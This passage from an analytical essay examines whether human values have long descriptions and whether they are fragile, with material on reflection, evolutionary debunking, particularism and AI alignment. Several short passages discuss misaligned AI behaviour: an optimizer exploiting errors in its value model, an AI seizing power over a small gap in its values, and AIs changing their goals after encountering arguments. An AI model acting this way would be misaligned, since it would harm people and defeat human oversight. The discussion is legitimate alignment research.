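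The formula doesn't support such a dramatic conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, and a program may need far fewer. If the numbers were real requirements, 120 million demonstrations would be worrying too. A good test, suggested in the post, is to ask people to make many comparisons and see when further answers stop improving predictions. With about ten dimensions, the improvement should tail off after roughly 150 comparisons, according to the post.

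The larger problem is that Abbeel and Ng's program starts with a formula for measuring each feature in any situation and only has to estimate how much the person cares about each one. If one of the features is "friendship", somebody has already solved the problem that the complexity thesis is about, which is how to specify friendship.

### Directions and elephants

In the discussion below the post, one commenter offered emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are low-dimensional. The commenter argued that if one direction, or a few, can take a model from writing bad code to supporting Hitler, then "an extremely small subspace" must underlie its understanding of morality, and presumably also the structure of morality in the text it learned from.

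Another commenter replied that the direction only indicates how the model's current thoughts score on a scale of goodness that the model already has. Models probably also have just one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but that doesn't mean anyone could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number.

The first commenter admitted to having been "a bit glib" and agreed that the model's concept of goodness must lie in the weights that the direction interacts with. But the commenter still expected moral judgment to be fairly compact. If we rated every possible action and calculated the principal components of the ratings, perhaps fewer than ten would explain 95% of the variation. The post's author added that the description length of each dimension can be high, "but not arbitrarily high". Another participant asked whether ethics might be close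 to some version of decision theory, in which case explaining it to the alien might take little more than the theory and a community's tastes.

I think the elephant reply is right, and some arithmetic shows why. Ten scores from 0 to 99 take about 66 bits per person. Suppose that a program with no knowledge of people needs 5 megabytes to define each of the ten scales, or 400 million bits in all:

| People described | Total | Average per person |
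|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000,066 bits | 400,000,066 bits |
| 1 million | 466 million bits | 466 bits |

Most of the bits are in the definitions, which everyone shares. If each definition took only 500 bits, people would still have the same scores, and a psychologist would still find ten dimensions. We therefore can't infer the length of the definitions from the scores.

The number of dimensions isn't a reliable count of concepts. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives an example in which a thousand features for different animals fit into a space of only 50 dimensions. A high number of dimensions also doesn't require a long description, since a few words are enough to specify the thousand-dimensional list 1, 2, 3, …, 1,000.

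The same distinction applies inside a language model. A direction in Nadaf's model is a list of 5,120 numbers, about 82,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The model has about 14 billion weights, or over 220 billion bits, and without them the direction is a meaningless list. Let θ stand for the weights and v for a description of human values. Then

K(v) ≤ K(v|θ) + K(θ) + c

Steering experiments concern the first term on the right, the length of the instructions for someone who already has the model. They suggest that these instructions can be short, at least for a rough summary of good and bad behavior.

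Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured this kind of conditional complexity for ordinary tasks. They looked for the shortest program that brings a trained model up to a given level of performance. Without such a program, the models they tested solved at most 30% of a set of school math problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 characters of plain text, a model with 32 billion weights solved 72%. The tasks were math, translation and following instructions, so the result doesn't directly concern values, but it shows how short the program can be when the knowledge is already in the model. The researchers couldn't estimate how long the program would have to be without a model, because that would require finding the shortest one.

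So far, researchers have shown that differences between people compress well, and so does a model's overall rating of its own behavior. Both results are conditional, since the psychologist's readers already know what benevolence is and the steering vector works only in a trained model. The only figure for the unconditional length is still the first commenter's loose upper limit of 8 gigabytes. The same commenter suggested finding out what fraction of a model's weights deal with goodness. Removing as many weights as possible without changing the model's moral judgments would lower the limit.

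## Whether values stay complex after reflection

Questionnaires and reward models record what people approve of now, but people change their minds. Someone might notice that they resent a colleague's success, decide that the resentment is petty, and try to be glad instead. If "human values" means what people would still endorse after much thought, describing them might take far fewer bits than describing people's present motives.

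### Wei Dai's objection

Philosophers call the end point of such thinking *reflective equilibrium*. To reach it, a person adjusts their general principles and particular judgments until they are consistent with each other. For example, someone may believe that lying is always wrong, and also that it would be right to lie to a murderer about where a victim is hiding. They have to give up or qualify one of these beliefs.

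Reflective equilibrium therefore acts as a filter on what people currently believe and want. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the method famous, filtered even the judgments it starts from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes his rule that "we can discard those judgments made with hesitation". It also mentions the objection that leaving out some judgments seems self-defeating if the aim is to describe the moral capacity people actually have.

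In the 2011 LessWrong post *What's wrong with simplicity of value?*, Wei Dai argued that, because of this filter, complex values may not follow from our evolutionary origins. Dai accepted that people's apparent values are complex, but suggested that much of that complexity may be "mere behavior" that people would discard after enough reflection. For instance, some people with Tourette's syndrome curse at random, and some get addicted to gambling more easily than others. A complete account of human motivation would include both facts, but hardly anyone would insist on preserving them in a good future. Dai argued that the godshatter story fails to show that human values are complex, without claiming that they are simple.

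Arbital's entry on complexity of value concedes that nobody can definitely establish the thesis without first settling on an account of what makes things valuable, such as reflective equilibrium.

The earlier inequality for histories and outcomes also applies to reflection. Let v be what a person values now, R the method of reflection (including any arguments and experiences it supplies) and v* the result. Then

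K(v*) ≤ K(v) + K(R) + c

If R is short, reflection can make values much simpler but not much more complex. It might preserve every detail, as the printer does with coin flips, or turn many different starting values into the same final values, as the funnel does.

Values can stay complex even if reflection discards many of them, though. If a person's present values take ten million bits to describe and reflection removes 99% of that, 100,000 bits remain, far more than a few simple rules would need. The complexity thesis is false only if reflection leaves almost nothing or reveals a short rule that generates what remains.

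### Which values would survive

One commenter asked whether Dai would discard boredom, sympathy for other conscious people, or the desire not to have an outside agent "optimize" one's life too hard. These matter more to most people than their taste in food. The commenter expected that most people who say they want simple values would refuse to give them up.

Dai thought people might well give up boredom after reflection, since they often wish they got bored less easily. Dai felt some resistance to a future in which everyone could enjoy the same thing over and over, but traced it to a dislike of things that look too easy, and then to a wish to be seen as someone who likes a challenge. That wish didn't seem to Dai like a good basis for a preference. Dai said the reasons for keeping sympathy also became unclear after long enough thought. Dai also proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that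 people would need a reason to turn an intuition into a preference, rather than a reason to drop it.

The result depends heavily on the burden of proof. If every value needs support from something else, pleasure fails along with sympathy, because few people can give a reason why pleasure is good. Anyone who ends up with values has to accept some of them without a further reason. Dai's method doesn't explain why someone should accept only one or two values this way rather than thirty.

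Another commenter argued that many complex values are *self-defending*. When people consider whether to keep their love of variety, they consult the values they already have, and a future without variety looks dull to them. A parent who could take a pill to stop caring about their child would probably refuse because they care what would happen to the child. The commenter therefore thought it fairly likely that much of the complexity would survive reflection.

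Someone replied that beliefs can resist revision too. A conspiracy theorist may treat all contrary evidence as part of the plot, but that is no reason to believe the theory. This is a good objection if there are truths about value that reflection is meant to discover. It has less force if a person's values are simply whatever they would endorse in the end, because they would still endorse a value that always resists revision.

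A later commenter in the thread questions whether reflection discards values at all. The commenter would rather write a novel than read funny websites, so disapproves of browsing when it delays the novel, but no longer disapproves once a good day's writing is done. On this view, people mostly use reflection to decide which values give way when they conflict. The commenter suspects that reflection could simplify what people approve of but never what they like, and that a future containing only approved activities would be dull.

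If that's right, reflection shortens the description only a little. The description still has to include each value that is usually overridden, and its rank. Ranking 1,000 values can take up to about 8,500 bits, in addition to the bits that define them.

### What utilitarianism leaves open

Utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, is the usual candidate for a simple end point. One participant in the thread pointed out that it leaves many choices open:

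- **What counts as pleasure.** A programmer could make a simple AI store a bigger number in the register that records its reward. It isn't clear whether the AI would then matter more. Nor is it clear how much a complex AI's pleasure would still count if someone gradually removed its memory and intelligence.
- **Copies.** If two computers run the same happy mind, there may be twice as much happiness or only as much as before.
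- **Averages and totals.** Adding a billion people whose lives are barely worth living raises the total but may lower the average.
- **Infinite worlds.** Suppose a universe contains infinitely many happy people, at +1 each, and infinitely many unhappy ones, at −1 each. If we count them alternately, the running total never goes above 1. If we count two happy people for every unhappy one, it grows forever, although the universe is the same.

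Choosing among versions of utilitarianism adds little to the length of its description. Ten independent choices with eight options each give about a billion versions, but 30 bits are enough to pick one once the options are defined. Most of the length would have to come from the definitions, especially the definition of pleasure, because a program would need to identify which physical processes are pleasures and how strong they are.

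Nobody has written such a definition. The commenter noted that many utilitarians had worked for 60 years without producing a theory precise enough to code into an AI. Dai answered that until recently they had little reason to try, and that brain science might help identify pleasure and pain. Dai also asked whether people could be indifferent to some of the open questions. For example, someone with no intuitions about infinite worlds might not care how an AI ranks them.

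Dai's best reply was that this argument, if it works, implies that *all* values are complex. It doesn't show that human values are much more complex than those of a machine that only maximizes pleasure, and the godshatter argument was supposed to explain that difference. The commenter accepted the distinction and was more confident that all values are complex than that evolution made human values especially complex.

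### Different starting points

Reflection may also lead people to different values. One commenter imagined it as a process in which people repeatedly modify their own minds. The commenter would begin by strengthening the safeguards against simplifying their values, and Dai would begin by weakening such safeguards, so the two could end up with very different values. The commenter concluded that this notion of reflective equilibrium was almost useless for building a safe AI.

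Dai agreed that people's values could diverge and thought ordinary thinking would be enough to cause this. People differ in their intuitions about particular cases and in how they settle conflicts between intuitions. Someone who feels strongly that morality should be simple will give up many particular judgments to save a principle that someone without that feeling would abandon. Dai inferred that defenders of the godshatter argument can't say that everyone who believes their own values are simple is objectively wrong. They can only say that such a person's plans would be bad by the defenders' own values.

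If so, human values may not have a single level of complexity. One person's reflective values might take 500 bits to describe and another's 500 million. An AI that serves both people would need both descriptions.

The disagreement affects which plan to pursue. Dai reasoned that if the answer might be simple, people could perhaps discover it within a few decades and write it directly into an AI, but that this plan is hopeless if the answer is certainly complex. Yudkowsky's alternative, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Another participant objected that a simple answer doesn't help people who don't know it, because they can only give an AI their present, complicated uncertainty.

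### An evolutionary argument for a simple ethics

Some philosophers start from the same evolutionary history and conclude that ethics is simple. Their argument is a form of debunking. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates debunking with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that learning how natural selection shaped our moral beliefs undermines them in the same way.

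In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer apply this to a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It seemed rational to Sidgwick to pursue one's own good, and also rational to treat everyone's good as equally important. The two principles often conflict, and Sidgwick found no way to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue roughly as follows:

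1. Selection would make people favor themselves, their relatives and those who return favors, whether or not there is any good reason to do so.
2. The strong feeling that these people matter more is therefore poor evidence that they do.
3. Selection would not make people care equally about strangers, because helping strangers at a cost to oneself usually means leaving fewer descendants.
4. People can nevertheless see by reasoning that everyone's good matters equally. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but it also leads people to truths that don't help them survive.
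5. So universal benevolence keeps its justification, and the principles that conflict with it lose theirs.

According to Arbital, truth-finding has a simple core but value doesn't. De Lazari-Radek and Singer in effect believe that value also has a simple core, which is impartial benevolence.

Whether values stay complex after reflection depends mainly on what moral thinking is supposed to achieve. If it aims at truths that don't depend on human attitudes, a messy evolutionary origin is a reason to distrust most of our intuitions, and the list of values that remains could be short. If it aims to work out what people with our attitudes would endorse, the origin of a desire isn't by itself a reason to drop it, so the list could stay long.

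Roger Crisp accepts that universal benevolence survives this argument, but thinks egoism survives it just as well, because selection wouldn't produce pure egoists. It would favor the attitude of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who joked that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother. His numbers follow Hamilton's rule, since brothers share on average half their genes and first cousins an eighth.

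In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) admit that egoism isn't exactly what selection favors, but answer that looking after oneself usually helps one's genes spread, while impartial kindness to strangers usually doesn't. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive". Another critic, Brad Hooker, offers a common-sense principle that selection doesn't explain: other things equal, one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative before a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that this follows from universal benevolence, under which the larger benefit always comes first.

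Derek Parfit gives a harder case, in which you can save either your own life after a shipwreck or the life of a stranger who would live somewhat longer. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek respond that the stranger's reason to want your help is stronger than your reason to save yourself, and that they have already debunked the contrary intuition.

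Crisp has since moved toward them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), a reassessment with the same title as the original paper, Crisp finds it undeniable that there is a reason to produce the most happiness, *other things being equal*. If two acts would cause the same injustice and one would also make people happier, no reasonable person could prefer the other. But this principle allows rights, desert or loyalty to friends to outweigh happiness in some cases. If they do, a full description of what to do would have to include those considerations and specify when they outweigh happiness. Crisp also thinks the rational response is to suspend judgment about such matters, since equally capable philosophers disagree about them.

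### Kahane's dilemma

Even if the argument for impartiality succeeds, it doesn't establish what to be impartial about. Universal benevolence is "empty of content" without an account of well-being, as Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out and as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit. One way to write a utilitarian's goal is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ is how well the first person's life goes, w₂ how well the second person's goes, and so on. The addition takes one line of code. It gives everyone equal weight, which is all that universal benevolence requires. The program still needs a way to calculate w. Hedonists need their missing definition of pleasure, while someone who thinks that friendship, knowledge and freedom improve a life in themselves has to put much of Frankena's list into w.

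A short account of w might solve this problem, but Kahane argues that debunking threatens the most obvious candidates. Few beliefs have a clearer evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. So if an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit favoritism toward one's children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, which utilitarians need.

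De Lazari-Radek and Singer could defend the belief about suffering in several ways, but Kahane argues that each of them also helps their opponents:

| Defense of "pain is bad" | The same defense of favoring one's family |
|---|---|
| Evolution gave us this belief, but reason independently supports it | Many people find favoritism toward their children just as reasonable on reflection |
| We are entitled to rely on our deepest convictions | The duty to one's children is among many people's deepest convictions |
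| Value depends on human attitudes, so its origin doesn't matter | Human attitudes strongly support favoritism |

They might also say that anyone in pain can directly observe that the pain is bad. Kahane replies that we can observe what pain feels like, but that it's unclear what it would mean to observe an objective reason against it.

Some views of well-being might remain even if we discarded all evolved attitudes. Kahane suggests a life of ascetic philosophical contemplation, celibate communion with God, or an ideal of artistic greatness that might even involve reveling in pain. These views might be simple, but few people would recognize them as their own values. Kahane expects that most people, including de Lazari-Radek and Singer, would reject them because they are convinced that suffering is bad. Rejecting them for that reason would be an appeal to intuition of the kind Singer has criticized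 for decades.

To avoid this problem, Jaquet (2018) proposes in *Evolution and utilitarianism* that everyone's well-being matters equally as an objective fact, but that what is good for a person depends on what that person desires. Desires would then determine a person's good, so their evolutionary origin couldn't make them wrong about it.

This combination may avoid Kahane's dilemma, but it doesn't give a short description of human values. The rule "satisfy everyone's desires equally" is short only if a program can ask people what they desire. Debunking arguments therefore give a compact rule for whose good counts and by how much, but they haven't yet given an equally compact and credible account of what is good for someone.

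### Debunking and the choice of values for AI

Anyone choosing goals for an AI has to decide how far to follow debunking arguments. Dale and Saad argue that these arguments matter whether the goal is to do what people want, to follow the result of a vote, or to act as the true moral theory requires. Debunking may discredit a moral theory directly. People who find the arguments convincing may also want different things, or want an AI to take the arguments into account. Debunking may also change who gets a vote. If people exclude digital minds only because of a bias that suited ancestral conditions, debunking that bias removes the reason for excluding them.

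Debunking some values would shorten the list. Dale and Saad cite attempts to debunk the desire for retribution, favoritism toward our own species, and duties that don't depend on consequences. But debunking can also lengthen the list. As people become less confident in their moral views, they may have to consider views they would otherwise have dismissed.

An AI might first encounter these arguments after training and then change its goals. If its developers train it to accept some of them, it may generalize too far. Dale and Saad describe an AI that correctly learns to reject bias against animals because the bias comes from human tribalism. It might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

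They recommend that an AI should change its values too little rather than too much. An AI that wrongly keeps an outdated value can be corrected later if it accepts correction, but one that wrongly drops an important value could cause a catastrophe first. They tentatively propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when most or all of its members agree. To test this, they suggest training three copies of GPT-4 to argue as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show the copies fabricated evidence that people believe early death is bad because of an evolutionary accident. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a human in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the human is imaginary.

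A single vote against would prevent the killing. But this protection depends on the members making different mistakes, and copies of one model might all accept the same bad argument. The proposal also favors inaction, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is dangerous in some situations, such as highway driving.

### Monism, pluralism and particularism

Utilitarianism is a form of *monism*, the view that a single principle determines what is right. *Pluralists* such as W. D. Ross believe in several basic duties that can conflict, like keeping promises and helping others. For example, breaking a lunch date is usually wrong, but not if you have to stop on the way to help someone injured in a car accident.

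Pluralism can need a much longer description than monism, but that depends on how the duties combine. Suppose there are seven duties, and in any situation each one can count for or against an act with a strength from −5 to 5. There are then 11^7, or about 19 million, possible combinations:

| How the duties combine | Bits needed once the duties have definitions |
|---|---|
| One duty decides everything | About 3 |
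| Each duty has a fixed weight, and the results add up | About 70, at 10 bits per weight |
| Every combination needs a separate verdict | Up to about 19 million |

*Particularists* go further and doubt that morality follows principles at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), their most prominent argument begins with *holism*, the view that a reason for doing something in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, the humor of a remark is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason not to. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism.

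Holism alone doesn't imply a long description, because the way reasons change with context may follow rules. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in an act's favor only if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, which is a principle even though it depends on context. If there were 100 kinds of reason and 50 features of context, and each feature could leave a reason alone, cancel it or reverse it, a table of these effects would take fewer than 8,000 bits, about as much as 1,000 characters of plain text. As with utilitarianism, defining the reasons and features could take far more.

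### Whether moral terms follow a pattern

A stronger claim, associated with John McDowell as well as Dancy, is that moral terms are *shapeless*. Cruel acts can include blows, jokes, silences and gifts. If "cruel" is shapeless, these acts have nothing in common that can be stated in purely descriptive terms, without words such as "cruel" or "wrong". No finite set of principles could then connect descriptive facts to moral verdicts, so morality would be *uncodifiable*. Graham Oddie, who has built a model in which values are both holistic and shapeless, finds it hard to pin down what particularists mean by codifiability. One way to make the question exact is to use description length and ask how long a program must be to get from the descriptive facts to the verdicts.

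Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some descriptive way. So in principle, a table could list every possible situation with its correct verdict. Both sides agree that such a table would not be a moral principle, since it would be enormous and explain nothing. If situations differ in 100 yes-or-no features, the table would have 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. A simple rule might generate the whole table, but if the verdicts follow no pattern, describing them would take about 10^30 bits.

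Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern. They begin with how descriptive information changes our judgments. We learn that somebody broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we think the act was wrong again.

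People make such judgments about situations they have never met. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of the argument. We learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples. If the examples had nothing in common, nobody could explain how we go on to apply the word correctly to new cases. So we must have picked up some pattern in the examples.

A particularist may compare moral terms to the word "game", Wittgenstein's example. Tennis resembles chess in some ways, and chess resembles solitaire in others, but perhaps no feature is common to all games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that overlapping similarities also form a pattern. If every game has feature A, B or C, then "A or B or C" describes them all. They accept that the pattern behind a moral term may be enormously complex.

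Tsu, who defends shapelessness, raises an objection from Jay Garfield. A pattern people can learn would have to be short and clear, given the limits of the human mind. But nobody has managed to state one for "game", let alone "wrong".

People can learn things they can't state, contrary to what the objection assumes. Most native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Language models are a clearer counterexample. They learn to use the word "game" competently from a finite amount of text, and that ability depends on billions of weights. A finite learner can therefore pick up a pattern that is neither short nor clear.

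A person might also judge new cases by their resemblance to remembered examples, without any rule. Tsu discusses this alternative, which draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on typical members of categories. But this way of judging also has a finite description. If someone remembers 10,000 examples at 1,000 bits each, a program needs ten million bits to store them, plus a method for measuring resemblance.

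The finite-learner argument thus sets only a very high upper limit on description length. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If it takes ten bytes to record which cells each one joins and how strongly, the whole network takes about 8 × 10^15 bits. That is far too little to store an arbitrary table with 10^30 rows, so whatever people apply when they make moral judgments must be much more compressible than such a table. But this limit is still over 100,000 times the loose limit of 8 gigabytes from language models, and it allows for either a short moral principle or millions of unrelated details.

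Shapelessness doesn't prove that the description is long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak version, in which the *meaning* of a moral word includes no descriptive pattern, from a strong one, in which the things the word applies to share no such pattern. Even if the weak version is true, someone might study all the cruel acts and discover what unites them. Reflecting on the meanings of moral words can't rule this out. Väyrynen adds in *Shapelessness in Context* that the observations behind the thesis have explanations that aren't special to evaluative words.

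The ceiling also applies only to the judgments people are disposed to make. If there are moral truths independent of human attitudes, they might need an infinite description. Richard Holton, for example, has described a view on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Some philosophers also think that even a wise person's skill could fail in a completely unfamiliar situation. The pattern the person learned would then not determine the answer, and settling it would add something new to the description.

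## From long descriptions to fragile values

The fragility thesis claims that even a slightly wrong description of human values would do serious harm. This needs its own argument, because human values might need a long description even after reflection, yet small errors in it might do little harm. Arbital illustrates the thesis with an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness that loses 50 of its bytes. An AI that maximizes what the other 950 bytes specify may produce 0% of the possible value rather than 95%. For example, the AI might get everything right about a good life except the need for someone conscious to live it.

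To state this more exactly, let u(x) be the true value of an outcome x, with worthless outcomes at zero, and let u′ be the flawed version. Let x* be the best outcome according to u, and x′ the best according to u′. An AI that maximizes u′ then achieves this fraction of the possible value:

u(x′) / u(x*)

Values are fragile if small errors in u′ bring the fraction close to zero. The length of u doesn't appear in it.

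### Length and sensitivity

A ten-digit phone number, the usual comparison for fragility, takes only about 33 bits. A 12-megapixel photograph takes 288 million bits without compression, but if someone changes 120,000 of its pixels at random, we can still recognize everyone in it. All four combinations of length and sensitivity are possible:

| | A small error ruins it | A small error hardly matters |
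|---|---|---|
| Short description | A phone number | A thermostat setting |
| Long description | A password of a million random digits | An uncompressed photograph |

Sensitivity to errors also depends on the description's format. In a compressed photograph, a single wrong bit can garble much of the picture, because the decoder uses earlier bits to interpret later ones. The shortest program for human values might be delicate in the same way, but backup copies would protect it. The fragility thesis is about mistakes that backups can't fix, such as leaving out consciousness because no one thought of it.

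How values combine matters more than how many there are. Suppose that an AI divides one unit of resources among 20 things people value, and that its designers forgot one of them. The AI gives that one nothing and splits everything evenly among the other 19. Let x₁ to x₂₀ be the shares:

- If the total value is √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₂₀, the AI achieves 97.5% of what was possible.
- If the total value is x₁ × x₂ × … × x₂₀, it achieves nothing.

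In both cases the list is the same length and is missing the same item. Consciousness is plausibly like a factor in a product, since nothing else on Frankena's list seems worth much without it. A life without adventure can still be good, so adventure seems more like a term in a sum.

### Missing values and learned approximations

In 2019 the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether examples like the missing consciousness, in which a definition of a good future leaves out an entire value, support a general thesis. She pointed out that a writer who spends an hour imagining careless definitions doesn't show how close a hundred people could get to a correct one in a hundred years.

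A program could also learn the definition of our values, so no one has to write it by hand. People are bad at writing rules for what a face looks like, but programs that learn from many faces can produce convincing ones. Leaving consciousness out of a hand-written definition of our values is like leaving nostrils out of the rules for a face. A program that has learned from many faces makes smaller errors, and the result usually still looks like a face. Grace therefore expected learned values to be much closer to ours than the hand-written ones in the examples.

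One commenter replied that a maximizer would look for "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. This is a serious problem for the comparison with faces, because a program that draws faces aims for typical ones, whereas a maximizer looks for whatever scores highest. Image classifiers can make confident mistakes on unusual pictures that wouldn't fool a person, and a search for the highest score could end at one of those mistakes. Grace's comparison is more reassuring for an AI that does ordinary things people approve of.

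Grace also doubted that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the result depends on whether they do so fast enough. Corporations and political systems already pursue goals that most people don't share, while laws and social pressure push them back toward what people want. Grace considered the balance between these forces an empirical question that had received little analysis.

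### Which errors matter

About a year later, Alex Turner argued in a review that people in this debate were talking past each other. Fragility is how sensitive the outcome is to an error, so we have to specify the kind of error and the kind of system that acts on it. A flawed description might be disastrous in a maximizer but tolerable in a *quantilizer*, a proposed AI design that picks at random among fairly good options instead of taking the best one.

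Turner mentions a mathematical result about maximizers that shows which errors are safe. In its simplest form, suppose that u′ never differs from u by more than ε. Then

u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because x′ is the best outcome according to u′. However powerful the AI is, it loses at most 2ε.

This is reassuring only if the error is small for *every* outcome. Dropping only 50 of 1,000 bytes can make ε enormous. If those bytes are about consciousness, u′ gives a top score to a universe with nobody in it. A learned model could also rate 999,999 outcomes out of a million almost perfectly and wildly overrate the last one. Its average error would be tiny, but a maximizer would choose the overrated outcome. A good score on an ordinary test therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to maximize.

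John Wentworth had made a related point under Grace's post. Two descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, and nobody knows how to define the distance that matters. In reply to Turner, Wentworth sketched a way to begin. Near the best state of the world, w*, value falls off roughly as

u(w* + d) ≈ u(w*) − ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

Here d₁ is how far the world moves in one direction, such as the amount of music in it, and λ₁ measures how much people care about that direction. Errors do little harm if they move the world only in directions with a small λ. Wentworth warned that this toy model has many problems, and one is clearly that a powerful AI might move the world very far from w*.

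### Mostly minor details

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that most of the bits in a description of our values are of secondary importance. Dearnaley estimates that the description is as long as a phone number with between a hundred million and a trillion digits. But a phone number's digits have no connection with the personality of whoever answers, so getting most of them right doesn't reach a similar person. In fields like medicine and parenting, some mistakes are fatal, but most are only annoying.

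He guesses that if a bad parent wrote a book on parenting, he would still agree with about 90% of its sentences. He thinks bad parents have often made one of a fairly small set of avoidable mistakes. Every possible 0.1% of human values could be equally vital only if there were a huge coincidence or if everything depended strongly on everything else. Evolved systems often avoid such dependence. For example, many biochemical pathways have feedback loops that keep a change in one part from disrupting the rest.

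Dearnaley also imagines that humans find a planet whose intelligent species has died out, leaving behind its libraries and a copy of its internet, and asks whether we could grow alien children and raise them with robot puppets as parents. He thinks we'd have a better than even chance of soon raising them better than abusive alien parents would, although we could hardly match the aliens' values to 99.99%. We could train a language model on alien parenting forums, and once the children could talk, they would complain if we got something wrong.

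The argument is plausible, but the percentages give it little support. An accuracy of 99.9% on 100 million bytes leaves 100,000 wrong. If 1% of the bytes are essential and the errors are spread at random, about 1,000 essential bytes are wrong. The argument therefore works only if the errors fall mainly on minor details. Dearnaley gives some reason to expect this, since teachers cover the essentials first. But he also mentions a doctor who has memorized 99.99% of a medical textbook and believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds. The alien children's guardians would also listen and change course, unlike an AI maximizing a fixed specification.

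### Slightly different values under strong optimization

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined fragility more generally. Suppose two agents have values that differ slightly after reflection. Their values are fragile if a future that one agent optimizes very intensely is worth little to the other. Mild optimization often satisfies both agents because they favor many of the same things. As optimization becomes more extreme, what they favor can diverge.

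One of Carlsmith's pairs of similar values is total and average utilitarianism. Curing a disease usually raises both total and average well-being, so people who hold these views can happily work in the same hospital. Now suppose that each can design a whole society with a million units of resources, and that a person who receives r units has a well-being of √r − 1:

| Designer's aim | People | Well-being of each | Total |
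|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 250,000 | 1 | 250,000 |
| Highest average | 1 | 999 | 999 |

The second society achieves 0.4% of the possible total well-being, and the first achieves 0.1% of the possible average. Yet the two aims differ only in whether you divide by the number of people, which takes a few bits to describe. So values with short descriptions can be fragile too.

The example assumes that the designers want as much as possible of one thing and have complete control. Carlsmith notes that both assumptions are questionable for AI. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, or follow rules about its own conduct as well as pursuing outcomes. Carlsmith would like to see a more rigorous case for the thesis and for the conditions under which it holds.

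The thesis implies that if people's values differ even slightly after reflection, most of us should find each other's ideal futures almost worthless. Robin Hanson similarly objects in the Overcoming Bias review that the book's argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants whose values had changed through culture or selection, not just to AI. A commenter replies that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it but a good engineer's changes need not, and that people who love fun can likewise deliberately create others who love it. This reply works for changes that somebody chooses with care, but culture has often changed without anyone choosing, and Hanson thinks culture makes humans quite pliable.

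Fragility also has a limited role in predictions that AI will seize power. Carlsmith argues that if taking over were easy, an AI already getting 99% of what it wanted might still take over for the last 1%. Fragility matters more when a takeover would be difficult and risky, because an AI with slightly different values might regard a future run by humans as nearly worthless, which would give it a strong reason to take the risk.

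### Short descriptions given human writing

Most of this debate assumes that someone has to supply the whole description of human values. But the conditional complexity of values may be much lower for a program that can consult human writing or a model trained on it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made an important part of the alignment problem easier than many people expected.

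Barnett's target was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The argument separates three things:

- **Knowing:** the AI understands what people value.
- **Specifying:** developers have a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as a person would.
- **Caring:** the AI acts on those values.

An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing, so its understanding alone doesn't give people a specification of those values. But people could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether an outcome was good, and it usually gave a reasonable answer. It also tended to follow what users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded that developers could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". Having this function wouldn't make any AI care about its ratings.

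The standard of "about as well as a person" comes from Barnett's reading of MIRI's examples. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center. The wish leaves out that she should survive and not be badly burned, which a person with ordinary judgment can notice. Soares used a similar example in a 2017 talk: Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

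Another participant restated Barnett's point in terms of length, saying that the program "call GPT and ask it what's good" is very short. Somebody objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is equally short, and that nobody thinks it helps. Defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the AI that makes the decisions. Both instructions are short because the model or person already has the knowledge, so their length isn't enough to judge how useful they are.

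A year later, Barnett regretted some careless wording but kept the main claim. Around 2015, many people on LessWrong imagined an AI that would follow its programmed goal so literally that the result would be disastrous. Language models mostly don't follow instructions that way.

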